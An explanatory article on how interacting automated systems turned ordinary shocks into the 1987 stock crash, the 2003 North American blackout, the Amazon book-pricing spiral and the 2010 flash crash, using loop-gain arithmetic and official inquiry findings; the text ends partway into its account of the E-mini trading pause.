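# Market crashes and power failures amplified by interacting automated systems: the documented episodes from 1987 to 2026

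## How automated markets and power grids react to a shock

Stock exchanges and electricity grids depend on automated systems, which act without a person approving each action. A trading program sells when a price falls below a certain level. A relay in a substation disconnects a power line when the current in it gets too high. Each action changes a price, a voltage or a current that other automated systems measure, and those systems may act in turn. Usually their responses cancel a disturbance or leave it small, but on several occasions since 1987 they have turned an ordinary sale or the loss of one line into a market crash or a blackout.

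The best-known episodes are the stock market crash of October 1987, the North American blackout of August 2003, the flash crash in US shares on 6 May 2010 and the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025. Investigators disagree about how much interactions between automated systems contributed to at least some of them. Commentators have also blamed such interactions for failures caused by a single faulty program. Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of how exchanges and grids work.

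### The order book

More than half of the world's financial markets match buyers with sellers through an order book, according to *Limit order books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010). The order book lists standing offers to buy and sell, ranked by price. An incoming order to sell trades with the highest offer to buy. If that offer is too small, the rest of the order trades with the next highest, and so on.

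In an example from Gould and colleagues, the highest offer to buy a share is $1.50 and the lowest offer to sell is $1.53. The quantities below are invented to fill in the rest of the buying side.

| Offer to buy at | Shares wanted | Taken by a sale of 400 | Taken by a sale of 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| $1.49 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| $1.48 | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| $1.20 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
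| No buyer | – | 0 | 200 |

The seller of 400 shares gets a little over $1.49 on average, and the best remaining offer to buy is $1.48. The sale of 1,200 shares uses up every offer to buy and leaves 200 shares unsold. Its last trades take place at $1.20, 20% below the first ones. The price fell because the order was large compared with the waiting offers, not because anyone learned something new about the company, but any program that tracks the latest price now registers the drop.

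Liquidity is the amount that traders can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much. Gould and colleagues say it is hard to define formally, so they use three properties from the economist Albert Kyle: how cheaply a trader can get in and out of a position, how large an order it takes to move the price by a given amount, and how fast the price recovers afterwards. Standing offers add liquidity, while immediate purchases and sales remove it. *Studies of the limit order book around large price changes* (2009) points out that cancellations also remove it, so an order book can empty without any trades.

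Many of the standing offers come from market makers, traders who continuously offer both to buy and to sell and earn the difference between the two prices. That difference also compensates them for the risk of holding a stock that is losing value and the risk of trading with somebody who knows more than they do. Computers in the exchanges' data centres now do this work. James Angel, a finance professor, told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that such traders steady the market because they buy on dips and sell on rebounds. He added that the same firms stop trading when their data feeds appear to malfunction, which is sensible for each firm but removes offers from the book just when prices look strange.

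Much of this activity is high-frequency trading, in which programs send and cancel orders within milliseconds or less and hold positions briefly. The term has no universal or legal definition, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *High Frequency Trading* (2016), so estimates of the amount of such trading depend on the method. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's market regulator, estimated that it made up 24% to 43% of the value traded in a sample of 100 European stocks in May 2013, according to *ESMA: High-frequency trading activity in EU equity markets*, a 2014 summary by the law firm CMS.

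*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used messages between trading firms and the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to trade or cancel, to find races in which several firms went after the same stale price. These races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and together they accounted for about a fifth of trading volume. The findings describe one exchange a decade ago, because the data cover 43 trading days in autumn 2015 (National Bureau of Economic Research, *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*).

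Staff of the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission concluded in their *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) that algorithms had improved many measures of liquidity in normal conditions, though studies showed that some types may worsen periods of stress. Liquidity measured on a calm day is therefore a poor predictor of liquidity in a falling market. Most programs in the crashes described here followed fixed rules written by people, but that is changing. ESMA (2026) included a section on artificial intelligence in its February briefing for national supervisors of algorithmic trading, citing the extended use of AI in the field.

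### Frequency, voltage and protection

A grid has to generate electricity at almost the same moment that customers use it. Grid frequency, the rate at which alternating current cycles (60 hertz in North America and 50 in Europe), measures that balance. It reflects supply and demand across a whole interconnected grid, as Maleki (2025) explains in *Fundamentals of Frequency Stability and Dynamics*, and it falls when demand exceeds generation. If a large power station fails, the missing energy at first comes from the spinning rotors of the other generators, which slow down. Engineers call this stored energy inertia. According to *Inertia and the Power Grid*, from the US laboratory NREL, it gives the controls of other plants a few seconds to detect the failure and respond.

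Solar plants, batteries and most modern wind turbines connect through inverters, electronic converters that do not automatically add inertia. Inertia therefore declines as these sources replace older generators. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, highlighted Texas and Quebec in *Fast Frequency Response Concepts and BPS Reliability Needs* (2020) because their grids are smaller and already have less inertia. Operators there take steps to keep frequency above the level at which load shedding starts, even after a large, sudden loss of generation.

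Load shedding means cutting off some customers, often automatically, to save the rest of the grid. In most of the United States, underfrequency relays start doing this at 59.5 hertz, less than 1% below normal, according to the engineering magazine *IEEE Electrification* (2022). The relays are needed because any part of a power system begins to deteriorate once load exceeds the available generation, according to GE Vernova's manufacturer's guide, *Load Shedding and Underfrequency Relays*. Generators have their own relays, which disconnect them at low frequency to protect their turbines. Losing a generator deepens the shortage, so engineers try to set the relays to shed customers first.

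Voltage varies more by location than frequency, which is nearly the same across a grid, so voltage can sag in one city and be normal in the next. Operators control voltage largely through reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that does no net work but raises or lowers voltage. Generators and other equipment supply or absorb reactive power, and it has to come from nearby because heavily loaded lines consume much of it on the way. Equipment can disconnect if a shortage of reactive power leaves voltage too low or an excess drives it too high.

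Underfrequency relays are one type of protection relay, a device that disconnects equipment when measured current, voltage or frequency leaves a set range. Protection relays prevent fires and burnt-out machines, but when they disconnect a line, its power shifts to the lines still connected. Suppose that three parallel lines each carry 100 megawatts, and each has a relay set to disconnect it at 140. A branch touches one line, and its relay disconnects it. The other two lines now carry 150 megawatts each, so their relays disconnect them as well, and no power can flow along the route even though every relay worked as its engineers intended.

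Ride-through is the ability of a generator or a load to stay connected during a brief disturbance. Its settings determine how far and for how long voltage or frequency can deviate from normal before the equipment disconnects. A short circuit can lower voltage over a wide area for a tenth of a second. If many plants in that area have narrow settings, they disconnect together, and the grid is short of power long after the voltage has recovered. If large consumers disconnect instead, the grid has a surplus of power, and frequency and voltage tend to rise.

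### Interaction, common response and single faults

In all the cases that follow, "interaction" means that two or more automated systems each respond to conditions that the others have changed. In the three-line example, a branch triggered the first relay, but the other two relays responded to current that the first had redirected.

A common response occurs when many separate systems do the same thing at once because they share a rule, setting or threshold. *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* (Chiodo and Müller, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of electricity companies that each switch on their customers' appliances at the hour of lowest demand. Because the companies all use the same forecast, they calculate the same hour, and a great many devices start at two in the morning. The paper classes this as a collision between algorithms, although no company's program has reacted to another's.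 An interaction begins only if the surge in demand lowers the grid's frequency and other equipment disconnects as a result. The distinction matters because staggering the start times would prevent the common response without anyone having to study how the programs affect one another.

Chiodo and Müller also count the losses at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, in August 2012. By their account, a technician left a piece of code off a server, and the firm's software failed to record orders as complete and kept sending them again. The firm lost a lot of money quickly, but this case differs from the preceding ones because the loop they describe ran inside one firm's own software.

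An episode qualifies as an interaction if it meets three conditions:

1. Separate automated systems acted. Components that pass data to each other inside one program count as one system.
2. Each reacted to a state, such as a price or a voltage, that the others were changing. In a chain of relays, the later ones must have reacted to what the earlier ones did.
3. The effect was larger than the trigger alone would have produced.

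The interaction is graded "established" if trading records, grid measurements or an inquiry's reconstruction support every condition, "disputed" if competent investigators read the evidence differently or nobody has published the evidence that would settle the matter, and "absent" if the evidence shows that a condition failed. An episode graded "absent" may be just as serious as the others.

The hardest comparison is between what happened and what the trigger alone would have caused, especially in markets. Engineers can calculate how far the loss of a given power station should lower the grid's frequency, and if it fell further, they can look for plants that disconnected afterwards. Economists cannot rerun a trading day without the trading programs, so they have to infer from the order of events, or from a model, how far the price would have dropped anyway.

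### Loop gain

A feedback loop is a chain of responses that returns to its starting point and either enlarges or reduces the original change. Loop gain, written *g*, is the size of a disturbance after one round of the loop divided by its size before that round. A shock of size *x* causes a further change of *gx*, which causes another of *g*²*x*, and the total is

*x* + *gx* + *g*²*x* + *g*³*x* + … = *x* / (1 − *g*), provided that *g* lies between 0 and 1.

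A gain of 0.5 doubles the original shock, a gain of 0.9 multiplies it by ten, and a gain of 0.99 multiplies it by a hundred. A loop can run for years at a moderate gain without attracting attention, then turn an ordinary shock into a large one after a small further increase in gain. At a gain of 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the disturbance grows until something outside the formula stops it, such as a rule that halts trading, a seller with nothing left to sell, a grid with nothing left to disconnect, or a person. Responses that oppose the change give a negative gain. At −0.5, the total is two-thirds of the original shock. Market makers and load shedding provide this kind of damping when they work.

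The gain can change during an episode. Suppose that a 1% fall in a share price causes programs to sell another 1,000 shares, and that selling 2,500 shares pushes the price down by 1%. The gain is 1,000/2,500, or 0.4, and an initial fall of 1% ends at about 1.7%. If market makers then withdraw offers until selling 800 shares is enough to move the price by 1%, the gain rises to 1.25 and each fall causes a larger one, even though the selling programs have not changed. Real loops have delays and thresholds, so the formula helps explain the mechanism but can rarely be used to predict the size of a crash.

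### Two booksellers on Amazon

The clearest measured example of a gain above 1 comes from the price of a book on Amazon. In April 2011 a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory wanted a copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, which was published in 1992 and had gone out of print. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) reports that Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones. *Internet Meme of the Day*, a 2011 post on the blog Nanopolitan, gives the prices of the new copies as $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95.

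Eisen reloaded the page repeatedly and found that once a day a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of a seller called bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Profnath presumably wanted to be slightly cheaper than any other seller. Eisen's preferred explanation for bordeebook's higher price, which is conjecture, is that bordeebook did not own the book, counted on its better customer ratings to win a sale, and needed enough margin to buy a copy elsewhere.

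Each day, both prices were multiplied by the product of the two factors, 0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684. They therefore rose by almost 27% a day and doubled about every three days. If bordeebook's price had started near $100, it would have taken about six weeks to reach the level that Eisen's colleague saw. Eisen remarked that the spiral needed only two sellers and factors whose product was greater than 1.

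Chiodo and Müller use the case to argue that people cannot monitor such interactions well enough. They print profnath's factor as 0.9963 and the daily growth as 1.2659, which appears to be a copying error. The Register (2011) quoted 0.9983 from Eisen within days, and the prices fit that figure. January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011) reports that Eisen watched the prices from 8 to 18 April, long enough for ten daily rounds. Ten rounds from $2,198,177.95 at Eisen's factors give a price within $50 of the $23,698,655.93 peak. With 0.9963, the result is about $470,000 too low.

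The spiral came from the interaction between two separate sellers' pricing rules. Each seller's price followed the other's, and neither rule could have produced the spiral by itself. If bordeebook's price had stayed fixed, profnath's would have settled just below it. Neither seller published its program, so the evidence for automation is the regularity of the prices, which Eisen could predict to the fifth significant digit.

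The loop stopped because somebody noticed it, not because of any limit on the price. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, again 1.27059 times as much. Chiodo and Müller write that one seller switched its program off, but Eisen does not report this. Anderson (2011) writes in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* that the price was back up to $237.19 by 23 April. The old factors could not have raised the price from $134.97 to that figure, so one of the sellers had probably changed a rule or typed in a price by hand.

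## The 1987 stock market crash and the 2003 North American blackout

In the stock market crash of 19 October 1987, some investors followed simple selling rules, as the two sellers in the Amazon spiral did. Eisen could work out the Amazon sellers' rules from a few days of prices, but the 1987 investors traded alongside thousands of others, and economists still disagree about how much of the fall their rules caused.

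The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6%, on Monday, October 19, 1987, after losing about 10% over the previous three trading days. President Reagan gave a task force 60 days to find out what had happened. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), usually called the Brady Commission after its chairman, Nicholas Brady, collected records of individual trades from exchanges in New York and Chicago.

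### Portfolio insurance

Pension funds and other large investors used portfolio insurance to limit their losses while still owning shares. A fund using it sold shares as prices fell and bought them as prices rose. According to McGraw Hill's textbook supplement *Two mysterious crashes*, the aim was to copy a put option (a right to sell at a fixed price), because too few index put options traded in 1987 for funds to buy this protection directly. A computer model calculated how to split the fund between shares and cash at each level of the market.

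Most portfolio insurers kept their shares and sold stock index futures, contracts whose value follows an index such as the S&P 500. The seller gains when the index falls, which offsets losses on the shares. Selling futures was quicker and cheaper than selling hundreds of stocks.

Suppose a fund holds $100 million of shares and the market falls by 10%, leaving the index at 260 and the shares worth $90 million. The Brady Commission found that, under a typical model, a fund would sell more than 20% of its portfolio after a fall of this size. Twenty per cent of $90 million is $18 million. Each futures contract covered 500 times the index, or $130,000 of shares, so the fund sells 138 contracts. If the market falls by another 10%, to 234, the shares lose $9 million, but the futures gain 26 × $500 × 138, or about $1.8 million. The fund loses about $7.2 million instead of $9 million, and under its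 model it would now sell more.

Portfolio insurance works for a single fund because its sales are too small to affect the index. In October 1987, however, it covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares, more than four times as much as at the start of the year. By the close on Friday 16 October, the insurers had sold less than $4 billion, although their models required sales of at least $12 billion. Over the weekend, one adviser told a client to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday. Other traders could see that the insurers still had more to sell, so they had a reason to sell first.

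### From futures to shares

The decline had begun on Wednesday 14 October with the news that the US trade deficit was about $1.5 billion larger than expected and that members of a congressional committee had proposed ending tax benefits for corporate takeovers. Share prices fell, and the insurers sold futures in Chicago.

Index arbitrage carried that selling to New York. The price of a futures contract normally stays slightly above the index. If heavy selling pushes the futures to 255 while the shares in the index still trade at 260, a trader can buy the futures, sell the shares and make about 5 points, or $2,500 per contract before costs. The purchase raises the futures price and the sale lowers share prices, so the gap closes. Traders sent their orders to sell these baskets of shares to the New York Stock Exchange through its automated order system, DOT. Under the insurers' models, lower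 share prices then required more futures sales, which started the cycle again.

The exchange records show this happening within single hours. Between 12:15 and 1:15 p.m. on the Wednesday, insurers sold futures, arbitrageurs sold $300 million of shares, almost a quarter of the exchange's volume, and the Dow fell 45 points. The Brady Commission concluded that the arbitrageurs had passed on pressure that others created. Its figures for large traders, in millions of dollars, show how the selling grew:

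| | 15 October | 16 October | 19 October | 20 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers' futures sales | 968 | 2,123 | 4,037 | 2,818 |
| As a share of futures sales, excluding market makers | 19% | 26% | 43% | 38% |
| Insurers' share sales | 257 | 566 | 1,748 | 698 |
| Index arbitrageurs' share sales | 717 | 1,592 | 1,774 | 128 |

Portfolio insurers therefore sold about $5.8 billion of futures and shares on the Monday, and three of them sold $2.8 billion of the futures. Mutual funds, some of which had to pay customers withdrawing money, sold almost $2.2 billion of shares, more than the insurers did. But the funds also bought more than $1.9 billion of shares, while the insurers bought less than $0.5 billion.

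The commission also blamed aggressive traders who sold in anticipation of selling by portfolio insurers, but its own figures give this claim less support. On the Monday, the investors it classed as trading-oriented bought $4.5 billion of futures and sold $2.6 billion. They were net sellers of shares, by about $0.4 billion. Some of them may have made individual falls worse, but over the whole day they bought more than they sold across the two markets.

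Portfolio insurance was only partly automated. Computers calculated the insurers' trades, but advisers passed the instructions to clients, who could depart from them. By Tuesday's close the insurers had sold almost $14 billion, while their formulas had called for $20 billion to $30 billion. The lag between formula and sale probably made the crash smaller.

### Monday and Tuesday

On Monday morning, many stocks in New York did not open on time because the exchange's specialists, the market makers assigned to each stock, had far more orders to sell than to buy. The published index still used Friday's closing prices for those stocks, so futures appeared to be at a record discount. Arbitrageurs placed orders to sell shares at whatever price they could get. When the stocks opened at much lower prices, most of the discount turned out never to have existed. From about 10:50 a.m. the arbitrageurs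 rushed to buy futures to cover themselves, and both markets rallied. The *Final Report* (1988) of the inquiry set up by Chicago's futures exchange also found that trading delays and reporting lags had distorted the relation between stock index and futures prices several times during those two days.

Between 11:40 a.m. and 2:00 p.m., portfolio insurers overwhelmed the rally by selling about $1.3 billion of futures and $900 million of shares, and the Dow fell by almost 9%. One institution sent 13 orders to sell shares, each worth almost $100 million. DOT was by then so backed up that many arbitrageurs stopped using it, which reduced the selling of shares somewhat but also reduced the buying of futures. The futures sank to 20 points below the index, making shares look expensive by comparison and discouraging people from buying them, and the Dow lost almost 300 points in the last hour and a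 quarter.

Tuesday's trading halt was the closest thing to an experiment on whether portfolio insurers were driving prices down. At 12:15 p.m. the Chicago Mercantile Exchange suspended trading in the futures, so most insurers could not sell. The Dow rose 125 points in 45 minutes. The futures reopened just after 1:00 p.m., the insurers resumed selling, and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. This is what one would expect if the insurers were driving prices down, but it is a single observation from a chaotic day, when companies were also announcing share buybacks.

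### Was the selling large enough?

The insurers' sales on the Monday were only about 0.2% of the value of US shares. Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein, the academics most closely associated with portfolio insurance, asked in 1988 how the sale of one share in 500 could lower prices by 20%. *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2023) quotes this objection as an example of conventional wisdom, which it represents by assuming that selling 1% of a market's shares lowers prices by 1%. On that assumption, the insurers' sales over the whole crash should have lowered prices by 0.63%, but by the paper's measure prices fell 32%.

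Kyle, who had worked on the Brady Commission's staff, and Obizhaeva predict a fall of 16.77% from the same sales. They measure how far each of about 400,000 large orders in individual US stocks from 2001 to 2005 moved the price. To apply the results to the whole market, they argue that time should be counted in trading decisions instead of hours, and that it passes about 225 times faster in the whole market than in a less liquid stock. Selling 5% of a day's volume in index futures is then like selling 5% of such a stock's daily volume every day for 225 days.

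Kyle and Obizhaeva's method leaves about half of the 1987 fall unexplained. They suggest that breakdowns in trading and the speed of the sales account for the rest. The method predicts a fall of 46% for the crash of 1929, when the actual fall was 25%, and a fall of 0.6% for the flash crash of 2010, when the actual fall was 5.1%. It is therefore better evidence that the insurers' sales could have had a large effect than of how large the effect was. They did not test the method on the August 2007 losses of quantitative funds because data on the sales were not available.

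The loop gain depends on how much sales lower prices, which is the point in dispute. With $60 billion of insured shares and a rule that sells 20% after a fall of 10%, insurers sell about $1.2 billion for every 1% fall. US shares were worth roughly $3.2 trillion before the crash, so 1% of them was worth $32 billion. If it takes $32 billion of sales to lower prices by 1%, the gain is 1.2/32, or about 0.04, and portfolio insurance adds almost nothing to a fall. Under Kyle and Obizhaeva's estimate, each dollar of sales lowers prices about 27 times as much, which raises the gain to about 1. Since insurers had made less than a third of the required sales by Friday, the actual gain would have been nearer 0.3, enough to turn a 10% fall into one of about 14%. These numbers are rough, but the gap between 0.04 and 1 is far larger than any error in the value of the insured shares.

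Gennotte and Leland (1990), in *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes*, suggested why modest sales might move prices so far. In their model, as in most, a lower price attracts buyers, but investors also use the price to guess what other people know, so a fall might mean that somebody has bad news. Portfolio insurers' sales are not based on news, but, as Brunnermeier and Pedersen note, other investors in the model do not know how much portfolio insurance there is. They mistake some of the insurers' sales for signs of bad news and buy less than they otherwise would.

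A simplified version shows how this produces a crash. Let *H* be the number of extra shares that insurers sell when the price falls by 1%, and *D* the number of extra shares that other investors buy. The loop gain is *H*/*D*. While *D* is larger than *H*, a slightly lower price balances sales and purchases. As investors become more suspicious, *D* shrinks. Once it drops below *H*, each fall brings more extra selling than buying, and the price has to jump to a much lower level before the market balances again. This can happen without any news. Gennotte and Leland found that such jumps could occur with relatively little hedging. Their model also implies that insurers could have reduced the damage by announcing their sales in advance, since nobody would then have mistaken the sales for a sign of bad news.

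The international evidence is harder to reconcile with this explanation. Roll (1988), in *The International Crash of October 1987*, compared 23 national markets and found that 19 fell by more than 20%. In local currencies, the US decline was the fifth smallest. Critics of the computer-trading explanation usually cite such comparisons, and History News Network quotes their objection that markets without program trading also crashed, some by more than the US. The US used so much portfolio insurance that its smaller decline than most other markets would be surprising if portfolio insurance were the main cause.

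One answer is that the other markets followed New York. Roll points out that several Asian markets began their severe declines on 19 October before New York opened, but US shares had already fallen by 10% in the previous three trading days, with portfolio insurers selling heavily. This could explain why prices fell elsewhere, but not why they fell further in countries with less portfolio insurance. Roll and the economist Merton Miller looked instead for new information that would justify lower prices, but Kyle and Obizhaeva observe that sufficiently dramatic news was difficult to find.

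The effect of this interaction on the 1987 crash is disputed. Trading records show that portfolio insurers and arbitrageurs each responded to prices the other had moved, but not how far the market would have fallen without their trading.

### What changed after the crash

The Brady Commission concluded that shares, futures and options formed one market, although separate agencies regulated them. It wanted a single agency to oversee the links between the three and suggested the Federal Reserve. President Reagan instead set up a working group of the existing regulators in March 1988. The commission also asked exchanges to record the customer behind every trade, because the stock exchanges' records identified only the brokers.

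The most visible legacy of the 1987 crash is the circuit breaker, a market rule that automatically pauses trading after a large price move. The Brady Commission, which investigated the crash, argued that a pause would let firms settle their debts and give buyers time to appear. It would also show investors that they should not rely on strategies that required selling enormous amounts quickly. The New York Stock Exchange adopted its first market-wide circuit breakers in October 1988, with a one-hour halt if the Dow fell 250 points in a day and a two-hour halt if it fell 400.

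### The alarm failure in Ohio

Power flows are easier to reconstruct than a day's trading, so investigators could trace the blackout of 14 August 2003 line by line. It was the largest in North American history, according to the official notice *Task Force Releases Report on Reducing Power Outage Risk* (2004). The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) estimates that it affected an area with 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and the blackout cost the country between $4 billion and $10 billion.

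The blackout started in the territory of FirstEnergy, an electricity company in northern Ohio. At 1:31 p.m. a generator at Eastlake, near Cleveland, shut down. It had been supplying reactive power, which was already scarce in the area. Grids often lose generators, and this grid could still have withstood the failure of another line or plant.

At 2:14 p.m. the alarm program in FirstEnergy's control room stopped working. It normally alerted operators when a line disconnected or a measurement went outside its limits. Engineers later traced the failure to a race condition, a software error that occurs when two processes try to change the same data at once. The program became stuck and unprocessed alarms piled up. The server running it failed, and then the backup server failed too. Technicians restarted the servers without realising that the alarms were still not working. The operators did not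 know either, and for more than an hour they took the absence of alarms as a sign that nothing was wrong.

FirstEnergy then lost three of the 345-kilovolt lines that carried power into the Cleveland and Akron area. Harding–Chamberlin disconnected at 3:05, Hanna–Juniper at 3:32 and Star–South Canton at 3:41. More current heats a line, which makes it expand and sag, and all three touched trees that the company had not cut back far enough. None was carrying more than its rated load. The relays correctly disconnected them in response to real short circuits, but each loss shifted more power onto the remaining lines.

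The task force reported that three of FirstEnergy's 345-kilovolt transmission lines failed during this period. Callers from outside the control room reported signs of trouble, but FirstEnergy's operators saw no alarms to confirm these reports. The regional coordinator, the Midwest Independent System Operator, could not give the operators a clear picture because its own grid-analysis software had not been in proper use for most of the afternoon. At 3:39 p.m., the smaller 138-kilovolt lines around Akron and Cleveland began to fail under the extra load.

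In the nearly two hours between the alarm failure and the start of the wider cascade, operators could have relieved the lines by cutting off some customers around Cleveland. The task force told the two governments that the blackout "could have been prevented". It blamed operator error, poor line maintenance and a lack of reactive power, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Task force* (2004). The alarm failure was a fault in one company's software, not an interaction between automated systems, but it mattered because it left operators without the information they needed to act.

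### How relays spread the outage

At 4:05:57 p.m. a relay disconnected the Sammis–Star line, which cut the 345-kilovolt route from eastern to northern Ohio. The relay had responded to an overload as if it were a short circuit, although the line had not touched a tree.

Relays of this type divide voltage by current. A short circuit makes the voltage drop and the current surge, so the result, measured in ohms, becomes small. In a simplified example with invented figures, a 345-kilovolt line has 199,000 volts between each wire and the ground and carries 1,000 amperes, which gives 199 ohms. Its relay has a backup setting that disconnects the line if the result stays below 70 ohms for a second or two, in case there is a short circuit on the next line and the relays there fail. If other lines disconnect, the current might rise to 2,700 amperes while a shortage of reactive power pulls the voltage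 down to 180,000 volts. The result is then 67 ohms, and the relay disconnects a healthy line that the grid needs to carry power from the lines already lost.

The loss of Sammis–Star created the same conditions on other lines. The task force timed the main steps:

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:05:57 | Sammis–Star disconnects |
| 4:08:59 to 4:09:07 | More 345-kilovolt lines disconnect in Ohio |
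| 4:10:36 to 4:10:37 | Lines and generators disconnect in Michigan |
| By 4:10:38.6 | Ohio separates from Pennsylvania |
| 4:10:39 to 4:10:46 | Cleveland and Toledo lose their links to the rest of the grid |
| 4:10:45 | The Northeast separates from the rest of the eastern grid |
| 4:10:46 to 4:12 | The separated area breaks into several islands |

As the direct transmission lines through Ohio and Michigan disconnected, power surged through Pennsylvania, New York and Ontario to reach customers around Detroit and Cleveland. The surge raised currents and lowered voltages along its path, so relays there disconnected more lines, and relays protecting generators shut those down too. This left too little generation in some of the islands into which the grid had split, and automatic load shedding could not keep all of them from blacking out.

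Operators had no realistic chance to intervene at this stage. The Northeast separated from the rest of the eastern grid only nine seconds after the first disconnections in Michigan, and no control room had a complete picture of what was happening. Better alarms, which would have helped FirstEnergy at 3:00 p.m., would have been of little use at 4:10.

It is established that relays interacted in this phase. Earlier disconnections changed currents, voltages and frequencies, which caused separate relays to disconnect more lines and generators. The final effect was far larger than the loss of one line in Ohio. Part of it was also a common response, because many of the relays had similar backup settings.

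Before the blackout, North American reliability rules were voluntary. The task force's first recommendation was to make them mandatory, with substantial penalties. Knowledge Problem's *Final Blackout Report Released Today*, a blog post that quotes the official press release, adds that the task force wanted NERC's funding to be independent of the companies NERC oversaw. Congress gave the rules legal force in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, and regulators began to enforce them in June 2007.

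NERC also wrote a standard for relay settings. Its most common form forbids a relay to disconnect a line carrying 150% of its rated current at 85% of normal voltage. If the line in the example above were rated at 2,000 amperes, the limit would be 3,000 amperes at about 169,000 volts, or 56 ohms. Its owner would have to lower the backup setting from 70 ohms to less than 56, and the overload at 67 ohms would no longer disconnect the line.

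## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 spread from index futures in Chicago to shares in New York, as the 1987 crash had, but it was over in about half an hour. The Dow fell by roughly 1,000 points during the afternoon. The Congressional Research Service called this the largest one-day decline in the index's history, which is true only in points. At its lowest, the Dow was about 9% below the previous day's close, compared with 22.6% in 1987, and it soon regained most of what it had lost since 2:40 p.m. No news that afternoon explained the fall or the recovery.

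The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees trading in shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, investigated together because the crash had crossed between their markets. Within twelve days, their staff published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Their later report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), came out on 30 September and reconstructs the afternoon from trading records and interviews with firms.

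### An order to sell 75,000 futures

Before the crash, investors feared that Greece would default on its debts, and by 2:30 p.m. the Dow was down about 2.5%. The crash started in the E-mini, an S&P 500 futures contract traded only electronically and worth about $55,000. Standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from almost $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it held against a further fall. The regulators did not name the company, but in the trade press, Daly's *The Telltale Trade* identifies it as the asset manager Waddell & Reed. The sale was the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position since the start of the year.

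The program was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time. The company had made a sale of at least this size once before in the preceding twelve months, using a combination of manual orders and algorithms that took account of price, time and volume. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell that time, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May.

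High-frequency firms were among the first buyers and soon had a net long position of about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts, competing for buyers with the program that had sold to them. Arbitrageurs also bought futures and sold either individual stocks or SPY, an exchange-traded fund that tracks the S&P 500, which spread the selling from Chicago to New York, as in 1987. The E-mini and SPY each fell about 3% in those four minutes.

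### How resales sped up the program

Trading volume is a poor guide to how much selling a market can absorb, because one contract can change hands many times. A pension fund that buys a contract and keeps it has absorbed a sale, but a high-frequency firm may resell the contract to another firm a few seconds later. Each resale adds to the volume without bringing in anyone who wants to hold the contract.

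Suppose that other traders' ordinary business comes to 10,000 contracts a minute, and that a program sells 9% of all the contracts traded in the previous minute, including its own. If long-term investors buy directly from the program, each contract it sells adds one to the volume. If trading firms buy first and each contract then changes hands five more times, it adds six. The loop gain is 9% of the volume added per contract sold, or 0.09 in the first case and 0.54 in the second.

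| Resales of each contract | Volume added by each sale | Loop gain | Program's sales per minute once they settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.09 | 989 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.54 | 1,957 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.90 | 9,000 |
| 11 | 12 | 1.08 | They keep growing |

The ordinary business and the program's rule are the same in every row. Only the resales differ, and nine of them make the program sell nine times as fast as it would with none.

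*The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) reports that about 99 E-minis changed hands per second on the three days before 6 May. By a rough calculation, a program selling 9% of volume would have needed about 2 hours and 20 minutes at that pace to sell 75,000 contracts. To finish in 20 minutes, it needed the market to trade about seven times as fast. The number of resales on 6 May is unknown, but they cannot account for all of the extra volume, because frightened investors supplied some of it.

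The resales are easiest to see in the 14 seconds just before 2:45:28 p.m., when high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The regulators' staff compared this to a game of hot potato. If these firms were on both sides of every trade, the 27,000 would count each contract twice, but 13,500 contracts would still have changed hands. A program selling 9% of that volume would sell another 1,215, about six times as many as the firms had kept.

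By 2:45:28 p.m., offers to buy the E-mini covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the amount that morning. Its price had fallen more than 5% since 2:41, including 1.7% in the last 15 seconds or so.

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which runs the E-mini market, objected to the attention given to the fund company's order. It pointed out that the order made up less than 9% of the volume while it was being filled, and that the company sold more than half of its contracts as prices rose. The regulators' figures support the second point. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the market hit bottom, or about 2,700 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 in roughly seven minutes afterwards, or about 5,700 a minute, while the price recovered. The program's heavy selling therefore made prices fall only when few other traders were willing to buy.

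### The five-second pause

At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard called Stop Logic halted trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The exchange had designed it for stop orders, which instruct a broker to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. One such sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next stop order, starting a chain of sales. Stop Logic halts trading when such a chain would move the E-mini by more than 6 index points, about 0.6% of its price at the time.

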